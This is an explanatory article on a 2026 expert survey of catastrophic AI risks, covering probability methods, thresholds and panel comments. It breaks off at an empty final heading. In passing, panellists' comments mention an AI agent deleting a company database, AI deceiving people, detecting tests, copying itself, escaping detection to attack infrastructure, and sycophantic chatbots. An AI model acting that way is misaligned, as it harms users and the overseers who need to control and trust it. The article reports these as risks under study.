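# Expert judgements on which AI risks are most likely to be catastrophic, and how mitigations change those estimates

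## What an expert probability of catastrophe means

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers who want to know how likely one is ask experts. The most detailed attempt so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. By the panel's average estimates, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of proving catastrophic within five years if organisations and governments kept to their existing practices. Five stayed above 10% even assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

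An expert panel's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is based on judgement, unlike an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire, which is based on records of many thousands of houses.

### A degree of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of "probability": how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. The panel's percentages measure the experts' confidence, which philosophers call subjective probability, or degree of belief. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

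Interpreting these probabilities as frequencies runs into what philosophers call the problem of the single case. If a probability is the share of trials in which something happens, then a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. The years 2025 to 2030 will also happen only once, so the probability of a catastrophe in that period would be 0 or 1 too. We could place AI in a wider class of cases, but then the probability depends on which class we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether he is classed as a male, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor. For AI, the class could be new technologies, new weapons or new industries, and the statistics don't determine which is right.

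The classic way to define a degree of belief is through betting. Someone's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. An expert who gives a risk 10% regards ten cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. Taken literally, the test works badly for disasters, because the winner may be unable to spend the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Later writers therefore ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would actually bet.

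Betting prices have to be consistent with each other. A disaster that kills 800 million people also kills at least a million, so nobody should think it more likely than a disaster that kills at least a million. A person whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Consistency is a weak test, though, because wild beliefs can be perfectly consistent. The usual way to check whether the probabilities also match reality is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen.

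Most people who hear a weather forecaster give a 10% chance of rain adopt 10% as their own estimate. This rule can be written as P(A | pr(A) = x) = x, where pr(A) is the expert's probability for the event A and P is the reader's. The rule is sensible for a forecaster with a long public record. Whether it is sensible for a panel on AI catastrophe depends on how good the panel's judgement is, which readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

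### Combining many answers

A panel's figure is an average, and the choice of average can matter as much as the experts' opinions. Suppose nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by ten, is 14%. The median, the middle value when the answers are ranked, is 5%. No expert gave an answer near 14%. If the tenth expert's answer fell to 45%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would not change, so one person can determine whether the mean is above or below 10%.

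That sensitivity is harmful if the lone expert misread the question and useful if the expert knows something the others do not. The mean also has a technical advantage when experts divide their probability among several outcomes, as the Delphi panel did over five levels of harm, because the means always add up to 100% and the medians may not. Suppose one expert gives mild, serious and catastrophic harm probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a second gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and a third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each level is 30%, so the three medians add up to only 90%.

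Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, gives medians. When most answers are low and a few are very high, the mean is higher than the median, and the Delphi panel's members did "diverge sharply" over how much probability to give to catastrophe. Some of the difference between studies' headline figures may therefore come from whether they report means or medians.

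Saeri and colleagues also publish a 95% interval around each mean. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the collected answers and recalculating the mean for each one. A narrow interval suggests that a different sample of similar experts would have produced a similar average, but it doesn't show whether that average is close to the truth.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are correlated, so 18 risks at 10% or more do not by themselves make a catastrophe nearly certain. If the 18 were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all stemmed from the same event, so that they happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they think the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

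### Delphi studies, superforecasters and conditional forecasts

The 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early trial at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which aimed to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons people gave, and each participant may revise. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that opinions usually draw closer together from round to round. Experts can correct a misread definition, or learn from an argument they had not considered, without deferring to the most senior participant. Agreement does not prove accuracy, though,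 and people may move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because they can see where it is. In *Delphi Assessment*, a review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers pick for their outstanding record on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. Some hold the title officially from the company Good Judgment. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a group of eight, seven with the official title and one with a comparable record. Studies of AI risk often question superforecasters alongside specialists. A 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Hadshar describes in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters have shown skill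 at putting numbers on uncertain events, but mostly on geopolitical questions, and that skill may not carry over to a disaster without precedent. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they accepted that specialists' probabilities might be less well calibrated.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. For example, the chance that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or one third. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone has had a vaccine halves the estimated chance that they catch a disease, and then learning that they have met an infected person multiplies it by 3.5.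 A starting estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%. Researchers similarly ask how likely a catastrophe is if AI systems gain a certain ability, and how likely it is if companies also adopt a certain safeguard. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk. Researchers usually state it in percentage points, so a fall from 20% to 12% is 8 points, or 40% of the original risk.

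That last step can mislead, because a conditional probability describes what to expect on learning that B is true, which may differ from what would happen if someone brought B about. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but this does not show that taking it nearly halves the risk, since healthy people may have higher levels for other reasons. Conditional probabilities can also make AI safeguards look less effective than they are. If a government imposed strict rules because an accident had just frightened it, news of the rules would be a sign of danger even if the rules worked. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their forecasts to be causal. Forecasters can estimate a safeguard's effect only if they imagine the same world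 with and without it.

### Where researchers draw the line

"Catastrophe" has no standard meaning in this field. For the Delphi panel, it was the top level of a five-level scale of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered questions about two kinds of event, one far larger than the other. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) studied the possible use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the threshold for that study in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

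| Study | What counts | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm on a similar scale such as global democratic collapse | Five years, to 2030 | Mean |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | Median |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Median |
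| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | Median |

A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, some 16 million times the 50 deaths that count as a major harm event. The same forecaster can therefore give a low probability to the first and a high probability to the second without contradiction. The epidemic question also differs in that it covers any epidemic that people cause, with or without AI. AI's contribution shows only in how the forecasts change when the researchers specify what AI can do.

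In two of the rows, either deaths or financial losses can meet the threshold. An AI-enabled fraud that killed nobody could count as a major harm event if it cost $100 billion, and could meet the Delphi panel's threshold if it cost slightly more. The sum of money is nearly the same in the two studies, but the number of deaths differs by a factor of 20,000. If the two halves of each threshold were equally bad, one death would be as bad as a loss of $100,000 on the panel's scale and $2 billion on the institute's. Nobody proposed those exchange rates, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their own examples may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. When an expert gives a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe, readers can't tell from the figure alone which of these outcomes the expert had in mind.

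### One year and five years

The periods in the table also differ, so a yearly risk must be converted before it can be compared with a five-year one. If p is the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − p for a single year and (1 − p)^5 for five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^5. For example, a risk of 1.5% a year becomes about 7.3% over five years. A risk of 10% over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year.

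Multiplying or dividing by five gives nearly the same results here, 7.5% and 2%, because the risks are small. This shortcut is inaccurate for large risks. Multiplying a 30% annual risk by five gives 150%, but the correct five-year figure is 83%. Longer periods also raise the total more than people tend to expect. A 10% risk in every five-year period becomes a 41% risk over twenty-five years.

All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a fast-changing technology. A forecaster might put the risk at 0.5% in the first year, then 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, which again gives a total of about 10% over five years. Someone who asked only about the first year would hear 0.5%, convert it to 2.5% over five years, and understate the forecaster's five-year estimate by a factor of four.

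## How the panel of 272 experts was asked

Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as anyone with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research on the harms of AI. They emailed specialists from a database of conference attendees, published authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. They could track replies only for the database and the nominations, where 826 invitations produced 163 completed surveys, or about one in five. If all 163 are in the final panel, the other 109 members came through the form and the networks, and it is unknown how many people saw those invitations but didn't respond. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

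To join, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 members, 228 met both criteria, 41 qualified through experience alone and three through research alone.

The members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Of the 227 who described their employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve worked in government. Nine, or 4%, worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, so the panel had little inside knowledge of unreleased models. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website,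 the panel also included risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors. A core team of five designed the study and analysed the answers, which they collected anonymously and reported only in aggregate. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design. The researchers say the bank did not influence data collection or analysis.

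### Three rounds of answers

The panel answered online in three rounds. Members gave their first ratings in September 2025, with written reasons if they wished, and could revise them in October and November after seeing the previous round's results. Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The feedback included a chart of the group's answers, an AI-written summary of the comments and the comments themselves. Some members' responses show that they read it. For AI misalignment, the category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, some experts doubted whether AI has goals at all, according to the summary. One member replied that this took too human a view of goals. If an AI coding agent deletes part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, the member argued, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one. Another member revised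 their scores for competitive dynamics, the category for AI races between companies or states, because colleagues' comments had led them to think that cutting corners on safety could cause quite severe harm.

The survey software filled in each member's earlier answers, so keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the expert had reconsidered it.

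The researchers averaged the experts' answers about severity, however far apart they were, because they wanted to preserve each expert's uncertainty. For other questions, such as who is most vulnerable to a risk, they declared a consensus only if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most ratings matched the median exactly.

### Who rated which risks

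The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Panel members rated only the categories they said they had expertise in.

| Domain | Risks, with the number of experts in each |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination (100), toxic content (58), unequal performance across groups (89) |
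| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (106), AI security vulnerabilities (103) |
| Misinformation | False information (71), loss of consensus reality (112) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence (96), weapons and cyberattacks (84), fraud and scams (93) |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (111), loss of human agency (127) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation (80), inequality and unemployment (66), devaluation of human effort (51), competitive dynamics (68), governance failure (155), environmental harm (34) |
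| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment (125), dangerous capabilities (120), lack of capability or robustness (127), lack of transparency (163), AI welfare (48), multi-agent risks (109) |

The numbers add up to 2,296, so members claimed expertise in an average of 8.4 of the 24 risks. One person's answer affects the average more in smaller groups. An expert who changed their probability of catastrophe from 0% to 100% would raise the average by 2.9 percentage points for environmental harm, but only 0.6 points for lack of transparency.

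Comparing two risks also means comparing the answers of two partly different groups of people. If environmental specialists tended to give higher probabilities than security specialists, environmental harm would rank higher even if both groups had the same evidence. Panel members all saw the full list of risks for only one question, which asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most.

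The researchers wanted categories that covered everything without overlapping, but some do overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. As the researchers acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

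Other categories describe causes of harm more than harms themselves. One member gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other dangers, such as autonomous weapons that threaten people far from the conflict they were built for. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because its effects belong in other categories. Both approaches are reasonable, but two experts with the same view of the world would give very different estimates if they used different approaches.

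### The severity scale

The survey's central question had two versions, one for business as usual and one for a world with pragmatic mitigations. The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, asked panel members "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. Members answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. The researchers chose five years because it was short enough for experts to draw on current trends and long enough for AI's abilities to improve sharply.

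The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and damage to human rights, democracy and privacy. Four of the ten are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
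| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
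| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

Suppose an expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 40, 25 and 15 points. The chance of catastrophe is the last number, 15%. The mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.40) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.3

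A second expert who gives 70 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and none to the other levels also gives a mean severity of 3.3, but sees no chance of catastrophe. Mean severity and the chance of catastrophe can therefore rank risks differently.

Mean severity also treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving ten points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by 0.1, as does moving them from "severe" to "catastrophic". The first step could be a difference of a few thousand dollars, while the second is at least $90 billion. Mean severity is therefore a poor guide to expected losses, which depend mostly on the top level.

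As at the top level, the examples lower down may not be equally bad. Election interference counts as "minor", alongside a loss of $10,000.

### Several routes to the top level

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the researchers told members to use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic based on only one of the ten kinds of harm.

This means the chance of catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of the most likely outcome, and often higher. For example, an expert might see an 8% chance of losses above $100 billion, a 3% chance of authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove), and a 2% chance of more than a million deaths. If no two of these could happen together, the chance of catastrophe would be 13%. If the lock-in and the deaths could happen only alongside the financial losses, it would be 8%. In both cases, the chance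 of more than a million deaths would be only 2%.

The researchers did not ask members which kind of harm they had in mind, and suspect that some focused on money because it is easy to count. None of the ten kinds covers harm to AI systems themselves, so for AI welfare the researchers asked members to adapt the human rights column. Members found this difficult, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts.

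### One event or five years of losses

Before the survey began, six experts tested it while explaining their reasoning aloud. The test version set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. The testers thought this was too low, and the researchers knew of estimates that some harms already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which they also considered the usual minimum in research on global catastrophes.

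The change left a gap in the scale between $10 billion, where "severe" still ended, and $100 billion. One panellist asked where to put a loss in that range. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up to a catastrophe or down to "severe". The researchers had considered adding a sixth level but decided that it would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

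Raising the threshold left unclear whether losses had to come from a single event. Two published comments, one on cyberattacks and one on fraud, put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five, and say losses already exceed it. The researchers removed all identifiers, so one person may have written both. However, they chose comments partly for reflecting patterns among several experts.

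Whether losses accumulate matters a great deal for cybercrime. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. That total is made up of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for organisations, and $100 billion in spending on defence. Saeri and colleagues cited this work when explaining why $10 billion was too low.

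The estimate is rough. For organisations, the researchers started with a British government survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack. About 16% of those businesses suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost an average of £8,260. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per business. The researchers tripled this to allow for other incidents, and they call the tripling a subjective judgement. They then scaled the result up to the whole British economy and then the world.

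For individuals, they used an American survey of six types of crime, which they assumed made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. They also give a share of 14% for 2024, which would more than double the result. Their 90% confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

At $500 billion a year, cybercrime losses reach the panel's $100 billion threshold in about ten weeks. Over five years they total $2.5 trillion, so crimes involving AI would need to account for only 4% of losses to reach the threshold. That share would be 20% at the low end of the confidence interval for annual losses and 2% at the high end. If only the additional losses caused by AI counted, AI would need to raise cybercrime losses by an average of 4% over the five years.

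A single event of that size would be unprecedented. WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. In GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, van der Merwe wrote that a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

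The scale describes its top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", which suggests a single disaster. The dollar figure does not fit that description, since $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. An expert who relied on the description would require a much larger loss than one who relied on the figure.

Anyone who believed losses already exceeded the threshold for catastrophe should have given that outcome nearly all of their 100 points. The panel's averages are far below that, so most members either read the question differently or did not believe losses were already that high. But the published figures are means, so a minority who gave catastrophe very high odds could have raised them considerably.

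Adding up losses also makes the forecasts hard to check. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on cybercrime are too poor to show a gradual increase due to AI. In 2030, experts might still disagree about whether losses from AI-related cybercrime had passed $100 billion, but a single attack that cost as much would be hard to miss.

### Harm caused by AI and harm involving AI

If criminals use AI to write a fraudulent email that they would otherwise have written themselves, the victim's loss involves AI, but AI may not have caused it. To find the harm AI causes, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened without AI.

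One panellist raised this problem when rating unequal performance, the category for AI that works less well for some groups of people. They asked whether the survey meant harm in absolute terms or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". Their example was a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so patients who need a transplant may die without getting one. The alternative might be an expensive blood test the same patients could not afford. Counting every death linked to the formula would then overstate the harm, because some of those patients would have died anyway.

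The problem is similar for unemployment. Another panellist noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in pay if they lost their jobs for a year. That could be a catastrophe by the scale's definition, even if AI made society as a whole much richer. The survey covered harms and included no instructions on subtracting benefits.

Some members apparently counted any harm in which AI played a part. The comment that put the cyberattack threshold at $20 billion a year refers to attacks that "include AI". Counted this way, cyberattacks could cross the threshold because criminals started using AI, even if they stole no more than before.

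When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the published results on an online forum, the commenter Vasco Grilo made the same point. He asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered every source of risk, not only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might merely associate AI with those risks because people are building it into almost everything.

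The researchers could have tested this by asking the same experts how likely each harm would be without AI. If an expert gave economic losses from fraud a 15% chance of reaching the top level with AI and a 12% chance without it, AI would account for three percentage points. Without the second estimate, nobody can tell how much of a panel estimate is due to AI.

The researchers adapted the scale from work by Simon Mylius and by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. CSET defines AI harm as harm "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system". This definition does not resolve the question, because the fraudulent email is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour whether or not the criminal could have managed without it.

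### The case for a single scale

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of the scale's weaknesses. They argue that any comparison of 24 such different risks requires difficult judgements, such as how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression. Leaving out everything hard to measure would have meant ignoring harms to democracy, rights and privacy, so they adapted the best scale they could find, tested it and accepted some imprecision. They think a better scale would need its own Delphi study, in which experts agreed on what belongs at each level.

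They also treat 10% as a convenient reference point for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below it. Lukosiute and colleagues note a precedent for the $100 billion threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to damage in the "hundreds of billions", although a 2025 Californian law on large AI developers uses a threshold of $1 billion.

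This is a good argument for using a single scale, but it does not explain why the instructions were so vague. Two more sentences could have specified whether members should add up losses over five years and whether they should count harm that would have happened without AI.

The ambiguity probably affects some risks more than others. Fraud, cybercrime and unemployment can reach $100 billion through millions of small losses, so their estimates depend heavily on how members read the question. An engineered pandemic that killed more than a million people would be catastrophic on any reading. The ambiguity may therefore have raised the estimates for gradual harms compared with sudden ones. The researchers suspect that members found it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top level than a slow social or economic change, which could have the opposite effect.

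## Which risks the panel judged most likely to be catastrophic

Under business as usual, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks, along with dangerous capabilities, the highest chances of causing a catastrophe by 2030, at just over one in five each. The table ranks the eight risks for which Saeri and colleagues or press coverage give a figure.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Mean severity (1 to 5) |
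|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 3.49 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 3.47 |
| Environmental harm | about 17% | – | – |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | – | – |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 3.49 |
| Governance failure | about 14% | – | – |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 3.44 |

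The researchers give exact figures and intervals for the five risks with the highest mean severity. For misalignment, they report that mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. The figures for environmental harm and governance failure come from the trade news site PPC Land. The researchers show the business-as-usual estimate for inequality and unemployment only in a chart, but it was probably above 11%, the estimate with mitigations.

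The researchers published three to five of the panel members' written comments on each risk. The comments show what kinds of disaster some members had in mind, but not how many others agreed.

### Dangerous capabilities

This category includes deception, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, weapons development and AI development. It also includes situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances (such as whether someone is testing it), and self-proliferation, the ability to spread copies of itself.

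Several members argued that these abilities are growing faster than anyone can test or control them. One said that larger models, AI agents that use software tools by themselves, and open models, which anyone can download, could help novices carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons. Another wrote that dangerous abilities emerge as systems get larger, so developers struggle to predict them. A third singled out specialised biology models.

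A fourth member thought that containment would become infeasible once such abilities had spread, and called the risk "low-probability but high-impact", although the panel's average for it was the highest of all 24. Some experts may regard one in five as a low probability, and others may have given figures far below the average.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

This category ranges from states that build autonomous weapons to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. It includes malware and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

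One member had seen AI's effects on cybercrime in red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Criminals now sell AI tools that find vulnerabilities, write malicious code and tailor attacks to particular people, so attackers need less skill. Another member noted that AI agents already beat humans in hacking competitions and find methods of attack unknown to defenders. This member compared cyberattacks to earthquakes because societies may be unable to prevent them but can learn to rebuild afterwards.

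Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, gave Burnham a similar explanation in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said that most modern infrastructure runs on software, which gives attackers a large target, and that coding and hacking are among the AI abilities improving fastest.

All of this concerns computers, and none of the five published comments on this category describes a biological, chemical or nuclear attack, although those are the most obvious ways a weapon could kill more than a million people. The 21.0% could therefore reflect mainly expensive cyberattacks, mainly deadly pandemics, or a mixture. These call for different safeguards, and the average does not distinguish between them.

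### How the two leading categories overlap

Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if misuse, misalignment or an accident could each cause it.

The test fails for AI-assisted biological weapons, which could fit both categories, as the researchers accept. A terrorist group that used a chatbot to design a virus would be using AI as a weapon, but the chatbot's skill in biology could also cause a disaster through misalignment or an accident.

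Panel members didn't always follow the test either. One gave the war in Ukraine as an example of harm from dangerous capabilities, estimating that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties. Armies that use drones to kill are using AI as a weapon, so the test would put those casualties in the other category.

The averages for weapons and dangerous capabilities are also hard to reconcile. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes malicious use as one of three routes to harm. If every weapons catastrophe also counted as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, only 0.5 percentage points would remain for disasters caused solely by misaligned or faulty AI. Yet the panel put misalignment by itself at about 17%.

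The most likely explanation is that members drew the boundary in different places. The two groups of experts also differed. It is safest to treat 21.5% and 21.0% as estimates of largely the same danger.

### Power centralisation

Members described several ways AI could concentrate power, some much worse than others. One member imagined the three largest AI companies collecting vast amounts of personal data and selling it to a government, which used it for surveillance. The same member also imagined people handing so many decisions to tools from two companies that they lost the ability to think critically, while the companies' owners gained influence over society. Either scenario could lead to a total surveillance state or authoritarian lock-in, both of which are catastrophic on the panel's scale.

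Other members focused on money. One calculated that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up 38% of its value, and said that most of them were now AI companies. A concentrated stock market is not itself a harm on the panel's scale, so this argument is incomplete without an explanation of how the wealth would lead to harm. Another member suggested that AI companies with more money than they could usefully invest might buy up property and mines, raising the cost of living for everyone else.

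A third member expected large AI companies to drive smaller ones out of business by restricting their access to computing power and customers. That could cost investors between $100 million and $10 billion, which counts as "severe". The same category therefore includes failed start-ups and permanent dictatorship.

Saeri and colleagues also draw on *Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that power is spread widely today partly because governments and companies need people to work, buy things and cooperate. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote leaders out. If AI replaced people in these roles, the powerful would have less reason to listen to them. The argument explains how power could become concentrated without a coup, but gives little reason to expect this by 2030.

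### Competitive dynamics and governance failure

Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics, the category for AI races, was "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race harms few people directly, but it gives companies a reason to skip safety tests that might prevent a disaster.

One member expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical manufacturers had done. This member thought the pressure to release would be stronger in AI because the winner might take most of the market. Another said competition for users' attention had led to chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, and cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Deaths on that scale count as "substantial", two levels below catastrophic.

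A more hopeful member thought companies could slow the race with only a little coordination. An AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, so every developer has an interest in preventing one. Developers could jointly own an insurance company, for example, and use it to set minimum standards and police each other. The member was less confident that rival countries could cooperate in this way.

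Governance failure covers laws and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. One panel member argued that a company that automated the whole economy could earn trillions of dollars, but if its AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold it liable. Companies therefore have an incentive to rush and to spend too little on safety. The same disaster could count under both competition and governance failure, because competition creates a danger that weak governance fails to stop.

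### False information

The false information category covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation is a separate category, and so is "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people unable to agree on basic facts.

Members did not keep these categories separate. One supported a high estimate for false information by citing scams, which the member said cost Australians about $10 billion a year, but scams are deliberate and belong under fraud. The same member suggested that a single viral post with false trade figures could provoke tariffs worth trillions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe by the panel's definition, but the member didn't explain why governments would base such a decision on one post.

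Another member described a more ordinary problem. False bug reports written by AI were taking up the time of the volunteers who maintain much of the free software that companies and governments depend on.

One sceptic thought the additional harm from false information would be limited. Many people already know little about public affairs and get their news from unreliable sources, so AI may not make them much worse informed. This could help explain why the panel considered false information less likely to be catastrophic than the other risks in the table.

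### Misalignment, environmental harm and unemployment

Experts who worried about misalignment imagined different futures. One expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a human software engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system with that ability might escape detection and carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Another member expected many narrow AI agents, each pursuing a goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. These agents' failures would be smaller and more frequent, so this member spread points more evenly across the levels of harm. A single superintelligent system would leave less room for intermediate outcomes, because the result would be catastrophic unless its goals matched human ones. Two experts who are equally worried about misalignment can give very different chances of catastrophe if they expect different kinds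 of AI system.

The estimate for environmental harm is surprisingly high, about the same as for misalignment. PPC Land cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. One panellist argued that environmental damage was already severe without AI, that AI added a significant amount, and that current politics made action unlikely. Another expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with good environmental management.

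The scale defines catastrophic environmental damage as devastation across a continent or worse. None of the published comments explains how AI could cause that within five years. Members may instead have been thinking of financial losses, or counting damage that would have occurred without AI. The group was also small enough that a few high estimates could have raised the average. If five of its 34 members had given an 80% chance of catastrophe and the other 29 had given 6%, the average would have been 17%.

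On unemployment, one member thought clerical staff, customer support workers and others in routine office jobs were most exposed, because AI can do many of their tasks and they have little bargaining power. Another noted that some companies were already laying off staff in anticipation of AI. These comments make widespread hardship plausible but don't show how likely it is to reach the top of the scale.

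### How firm the ranking is

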